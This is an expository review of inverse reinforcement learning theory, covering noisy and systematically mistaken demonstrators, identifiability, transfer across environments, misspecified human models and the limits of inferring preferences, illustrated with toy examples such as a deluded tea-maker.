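The experiments used 200 trials per problem, with 100 questions per trial and 500 random candidate rewards. The candidates always included the true reward, although some false ones could start with a higher probability. On random problems with 10 states, GBS-IRL did slightly better than two earlier ways of choosing questions, but the differences had little effect on how well the learned policies performed the task. On problems with 50 or 100 states, it performed better with a large number of actions than the only earlier method still fast enough to test.

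The learner learned faster on larger problems with more structure. It needed only about 10 questions to single out the right candidate in a driving simulation with 16,875 states, but about 20 in a maze with 900 states. Melo and Lopes suggest that the maze was harder because its only reward was at the goal, so many candidates implied similar policies. Both numbers are far lower than the bound would imply, but they depend on the right candidate being on the list.

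Bajgar and colleagues don't use a list. They prove a bound for a softmax demonstrator with a known η and describe it as the first such guarantee for active IRL with noisy demonstrations. Melo and Lopes proved theirs 12 years earlier, though with a simpler model of mistakes. The 2025 result also differs in requiring only that the learner find a policy that probably loses little value, even if some of its actions are wrong.

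The bound is very loose. It grows with the square of the number of states and roughly the seventh power of the number of actions. For the original two-state kettle, with η = 1 and γ = 0.9, it allows an average of about 310,000 questions before the robot is 95 per cent sure of losing no more than one unit of value. Yet in the experiment with two starting cells, the same approach solved a grid of 100 states within 50 questions. The theorem establishes that the learner will eventually succeed, but it is no use for planning how long to spend with a demonstrator.

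### Mistakes that repeat

In Melo and Lopes's model, each wrong answer is independent of the others, so asking again helps. But people also make mistakes for lasting reasons. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) lists short-sightedness, false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting (giving too much weight to immediate rewards) among the errors that later methods try to handle.

The deluded tea-maker, who reheats a hot kettle four times out of five, has a false belief of this kind. The 2010 formula identifies reheating as the best action, and the 2013 bound fails too. Since b is 0.8 at the hot kettle, the learner would have to assume an error rate above 0.8 to satisfy the theorem, which makes ε negative. Because ε is the smallest value across all states, one such belief removes the guarantee, even if the person acts perfectly everywhere else.

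Some experimental evidence suggests that repeated errors do more damage. In a bachelor's thesis, *Investigating the Extent to which Inverse Reinforcement Learning can Learn Rewards*, Perdikis (2023) compared three kinds of error on a simulated 5 × 5 grid, with 200 demonstrations in each run and 100 runs per setting. In the first, demonstrators occasionally took a random action. In the second, most demonstrations were perfect and a few were very bad. In the third, all the demonstrators had the same distorted habits in the same states. The learner, which used a different IRL algorithm from Melo's, tolerated the first two kinds of error better than the shared habits.

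Even the demonstrator's habitual errors were artificial, since a random process chose which actions to distort. A false belief about kettles, for example, would bias every decision involving hot water in the same direction. Melo and his co-authors tested misread actions, deliberate gaps and randomly generated mistakes, so their results are weak evidence of how well a learner would cope with a person who is consistently wrong.

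## Later theory and the inference of human objectives

Economists were inferring preferences from sequences of choices well before Ng and Russell's paper. Their field, dynamic discrete choice, studies decisions such as which job offer a worker accepts. Hotz and Miller showed in 1993 that choice probabilities determine the differences between the Q-values in a state, as van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) note in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*. The 2010 derivation relies on the same fact. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, credits Magnac and Thesmar (2002) with the classical result on what can be identified from behaviour. Behaviour alone leaves one number per state undetermined, and an observer who knows the reward of one "anchor" action in each state can work out the other rewards.

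Economists attribute the randomness to rewards the observer can't see, not to mistakes. In their model, every action carries an extra reward that varies from moment to moment and that only the person acting knows. Someone might leave by the back door today because the sun is on that side. If these extra rewards follow a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve, the choice probabilities take the softmax form. The Q-values then mean something slightly different, because they include the benefit of being able to choose whichever action appeals most at each later step.

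Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, studied a demonstrator who randomises on purpose. This demonstrator maximises reward plus 1/η times the entropy of its choices, a measure of how evenly it spreads them. For any choice of V, exactly one reward makes the observed policy optimal in this sense and gives the states the values V:

r(x, a) = (1/η) ln π(x, a) + V(x) − γ Σ_y P_a(x, y) V(y)

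The 2010 formula is the same except that Melo and colleagues first subtract the logarithm of the highest probability in the state. Kang proves that the economists' model and the entropy model produce the same policy from any given reward when they are put on the same scale, so nobody could distinguish them from behaviour, however much they observed.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* covers optimal, entropy-maximising and softmax demonstrators, and states that no earlier work had analysed the softmax one. But Melo and colleagues had done so 14 years earlier, for rewards that depend on the state and action.

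### Same behaviour, opposite conclusions

The small difference between the 2010 and 2021 formulas can reverse the inferred best policy. Suppose someone in state x chooses among three actions with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The first action keeps them in x. The other two lead to y, which nobody ever leaves, and where the person takes their favourite action 99 per cent of the time. Let γ be 0.9 and η be 2, and set V to 0 in both states. A planner that simply maximises reward then faces these totals:

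| Plan | Total under the 2010 reward | Total under the 2021 reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in x forever | 0 | −4.58 |
| Leave for y at once | −0.14 | −0.65 |

Under the 2021 formula, staying gives a reward of (ln 0.4)/2 = −0.458 at every step, which adds up to −4.58. Leaving gives −0.602 once and then −0.005 per step. Leaving is therefore optimal under the 2021 reward, whereas staying is optimal under the 2010 reward.

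Another choice of V wouldn't help, because shaping never changes which policy is best. The two solution sets have no reward in common here. They differ by (1/η) times the logarithm of the top probability, which is −0.458 in x and −0.005 in y. When the demonstrator is equally decisive in every state, this difference is constant and the models give the same best policy.

The right conclusion depends on why the person's actions vary. If the variations are mistakes, staying is best, and a robot should stay every time. If they reflect passing tastes, x is a good place for the person because they can always pick what appeals at that moment. A robot that can't see those tastes can't match its choices to them, so it would do better for the person by leaving. The action frequencies are identical in both cases.

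### When the dynamics change

Melo and colleagues treat the choice among the rewards that fit the demonstrations as unimportant, since all of them lead to the same policy. This is correct while the dynamics stay fixed, and van der Laan and colleagues extend it from the best policy to comparisons between any two policies. They show that, under the entropy model, the logarithm of the observed policy can replace the unknown reward in these comparisons because shaping cancels out. They also derive valid confidence intervals for the comparisons.

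*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out that the claim can fail when the transition probabilities change. Of the two indistinguishable people in the warm room, one mildly dislikes the doors, while the other enjoys them (8.374 for the front door) but hates being outside. If the front door is replaced with a revolving door that always returns to the room, the first person still stays put, but the second goes through it repeatedly, collecting 8.374 each time, for a total of 83.74.

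A system meant to pursue someone's aims will usually face different dynamics from that person, if only because it has its own body and abilities. A robot may carry six cups at once or be unable to use stairs. Economists have the same problem when they evaluate a policy that no government has tried. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a study of car owners in Denmark, where the tax on new cars has long been among the highest in the world and has hardly varied. To predict the effect of a lower tax, the researchers had to estimate what drivers wanted, because they had almost no data on behaviour under other rates.

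Observing the person in a second environment can supply the missing information. Cao and colleagues assume that the reward is the same in both environments but that the transition probabilities or the discount factors differ. The learner writes the formula above once for each environment and sets the two expressions for r(x, a) equal. With n states and m actions, this gives nm linear equations for 2n unknown state values. If the environments differ enough, the equations determine the reward up to an added constant, which does not affect the policy.

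Watching what the person in the warm room does with the revolving door would settle the question, as would watching a less patient person with the same tastes. Suppose being outside carries a penalty of 1 per step forever. The discounted total is 10 when γ is 0.9 but only 2 when γ is 0.5, so a less patient person who loves doors would walk out.

The second environment also makes it possible to check the assumptions behind the inference, which can't be done with only one. If no reward fits the behaviour in both, the person's reward has changed or the model of the person is wrong. But if the two environments are nearly alike, small errors in the estimated frequencies lead to large errors in the reward.

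Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner choose the environments. It first cycles through a fixed list of them to get a rough estimate of the reward, then requests each further demonstration in the environment that would reveal most about the parts of the reward still in doubt. Villin and colleagues prove that the value lost in the worst environment on the list shrinks roughly as 1/n after n rounds, however long the list is. In their experiments, the learner needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to reach an equally transferable reward.

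The proof assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the learner knows the expert's η. It extends to environments outside the list, but with a bias that more demonstrations can't remove, so the robot may still get the revolving door wrong if it is unlike anything on the list.

### Learning with the wrong model of the person

All these results assume that the learner has a correct model of how the person's choices depend on the reward. Chan and colleagues tested the effect of a wrong model by simulating people with various kinds of irrationality. They compared a learner that had the correct model of each kind with one that always assumed a softmax demonstrator with η = 10. Assuming the wrong model harmed inference far more than the irrationality itself did.

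One of their examples is a person who plans no more than four steps ahead. The person walks to a nearby reward at the bottom of a grid because the larger one at the top is more than four steps away. The softmax learner assumes that the person considered both rewards, so it infers that the bottom one can't be much smaller than the top one.

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved a pessimistic and an optimistic result about how much errors in the model of the human affect the inferred reward. The pessimistic result concerns actions on a continuous scale, such as how hard to press a pedal. For any dataset, they construct a demonstrator who is as close as one likes to the assumed model in every state and under every reward. Even so, the squared error between the inferred reward and the demonstrator's true reward exceeds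 half of the largest squared distance between any two candidate rewards.

Hong and colleagues' construction adds a very narrow spike of probability at the actions in the data, but only under a reward far from the one the learner would infer. The spike makes that distant reward the best explanation of the data, but the learner's model leaves it out. They reasonably regard this as unlikely in practice, because real biases don't depend on which actions an observer happened to record.

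Their optimistic theorem bounds the expected squared error in the reward parameters by

(2/c) × D,

where D is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's true choice probabilities and the assumed ones. This divergence is zero when the two are identical. The constant c measures how sharply the data favour one reward over its neighbours. If the theorem's conditions hold, improving the model of the person steadily tightens the limit on the error.

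The two main conditions are that the true reward is identifiable, which excludes all ambiguity from shaping, and that the action probabilities are strongly log-concave in the reward parameters. The second condition roughly means that an action that becomes less likely as a reward rises must not become more likely again as the reward rises further. For example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla shouldn't switch to vanilla because chocolate gets even better. Hong and colleagues find this condition natural, but they also give a simple navigation problem that violates it.

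For false beliefs, they bound D by 2mR/(1 − γ)² times the error in the believed transition probabilities, where m is the number of actions and R the largest reward. With the kettle's two actions, a maximum reward of 10 and γ = 0.9, the multiplier is 4,000, so an error of 0.01 in the beliefs would allow a divergence of up to 40. The deluded tea-maker reheats a hot kettle four times out of five, while the softmax model with η = 1 predicts about one in four, yet the divergence in that state is only 0.61. Less bias therefore lowers the upper limit on the error, but the bound can't show that a small false belief is harmless.

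The experiments are more encouraging. Hong and colleagues had ten people play Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate the pooled games and treated it as the true human policy. As they moved the learner's assumed model in steps from near-perfect play towards that policy, the error in the inferred reward fell. But the only unknown in the reward was the horizontal position of the pad. A person's objectives have many more dimensions, and nobody has the true human policy to move the model towards.

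Collecting more demonstrations doesn't correct a wrong model. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) extend the identifiability results to continuous states and actions and prove that the squared error in the reward parameters falls as 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. Their guarantee also covers misspecified models, but in that case the learner approaches the best-fitting reward in its class, which need not be the person's reward. The guarantee of Villin and colleagues likewise includes an extra error term, proportional to the expert's suboptimality, when the expert is misspecified.

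### Inferring the irrationality as well

If the learner's model of the person might be wrong, the learner could try to infer the model along with the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour alone isn't enough to infer both. They represent a person as a reward and a planner, which is any rule that turns a reward into a policy. The planner includes all of the person's skill, biases and false beliefs. The softmax rule with a given η is one such planner.

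Any reward is then compatible with any behaviour, since some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward. The tea-maker may want tea and be good at getting it, want nothing and follow a fixed routine, or hate tea and always do the opposite of what would serve them. Even an observer who knows the complete policy can't tell which is true, and unlike the ambiguity in the warm room, this one may remain after observing more environments. Armstrong and Mindermann also apply an earlier result on corrupted rewards to show that, whatever policy a robot adopts, there is a reward under which its loss is at least half of the worst possible loss.

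A preference for simple explanations does not rule out the perverse account, absurd as it may seem. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Any such pair must contain enough information to reproduce the policy, so it can't be much shorter than a description of the policy itself. The account with the fixed routine is barely longer than that description, since it adds only a reward of zero. A realistic account of human psychology is considerably longer. Turning the realistic account into the perverse one takes only two minus signs, one on the reward and one on the planner.

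This argument is partly informal. Program length depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann concede that defining a reasonable language is an open problem. The realistic account could be the shortest in a contrived language, but choosing a language for that purpose would be hard to defend because it would assume the answer.

Melo and colleagues avoid the problem by fixing the planner in advance. The softmax model assumes that better actions are more likely, which excludes both the fixed routine and the perverse tea-maker. Armstrong and Mindermann call such an assumption normative, because no observation of behaviour could establish it. They don't conclude that inferring preferences is hopeless, because people often agree about when someone is being irrational. People must therefore share some normative assumptions, and a learner could be given the same ones.

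One candidate assumption is that people choose better when they know the facts. If the deluded tea-maker stops reheating the kettle after being shown a thermometer, a learner with this assumption can attribute the reheating to a false belief and still conclude that the tea-maker wants hot tea. Without the assumption, the learner only has another change in behaviour to explain.

Researchers have also built specific biases, such as hyperbolic discounting, into the planner, and tried to learn biases from data. According to Hong and colleagues, Shah and colleagues tried the second approach in 2019 with demonstrations from several similar tasks, and found the biases difficult to learn without prior knowledge of them.

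### Bounds on error and missing information

Kim and colleagues infer rewards from several people's demonstrations without a detailed model of their mistakes. None of the demonstrators need be optimal, but the learner is given an upper limit on how much value each one loses. It keeps every reward under which all the limits hold. Adding a demonstrator can shrink this set but never enlarge it, and the true reward stays in the set as long as the limits are correct.

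Kim and colleagues prove that the remaining rewards make the truly optimal policy nearly optimal in two situations. In the first, some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally and has low stated limits. In the second, the demonstrators' failings are varied enough that every seriously wrong reward violates at least one demonstrator's limit, even if no mixture is near-optimal. They also construct cases where their method succeeds but an entropy-based method and one based on ranking the demonstrators keep a fixed error.

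The approach can accommodate systematic mistakes if the learner is given a high enough limit on the demonstrator's loss, but that limit may also admit wrong rewards. Starting from a hot kettle, the deluded tea-maker earns about 7.14 on average instead of 10, a loss of about 2.86. A learner told that this person loses at most 3 would correctly keep the true reward. It would also keep a reward that gives 1.2 for each reheating, under which the person loses only about 1.43, and it would need other demonstrators to rule that reward out. Setting the limit also requires knowing roughly how well the tea-maker is doing, which is hard to judge without knowing what they want.

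Apparent mistakes sometimes come from gaps in the records. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of doctors who prescribe treatment A to the quarter of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to everyone else. If the dataset omits blood pressure, the doctors seem to prefer B but choose A by mistake 25 per cent of the time. The 2010 formula would give treatment A an advantage of −(ln 3)/η, or about −1.10/η, for every patient, including those who need it.

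Benac and colleagues' method first fits an ordinary reward to the recorded data. It then looks for the smallest adjustments to that reward, separately for each patient's history, that would make the doctors' actions look near-optimal. The size of the adjustments indicates how much information might be missing, but doesn't recover that information. In tests that included navigation tasks, a simulator of cancer treatment and intensive-care records, the adjustments grew as more information was missing and changed little when the missing details were unimportant.

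This method depends on trusting the doctors, which is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. The assumption is plausible for clinicians with years of training, but it would fail for the deluded tea-maker. The method would infer that this person likes reheating water, then look for missing information to explain the one time in five that they poured.
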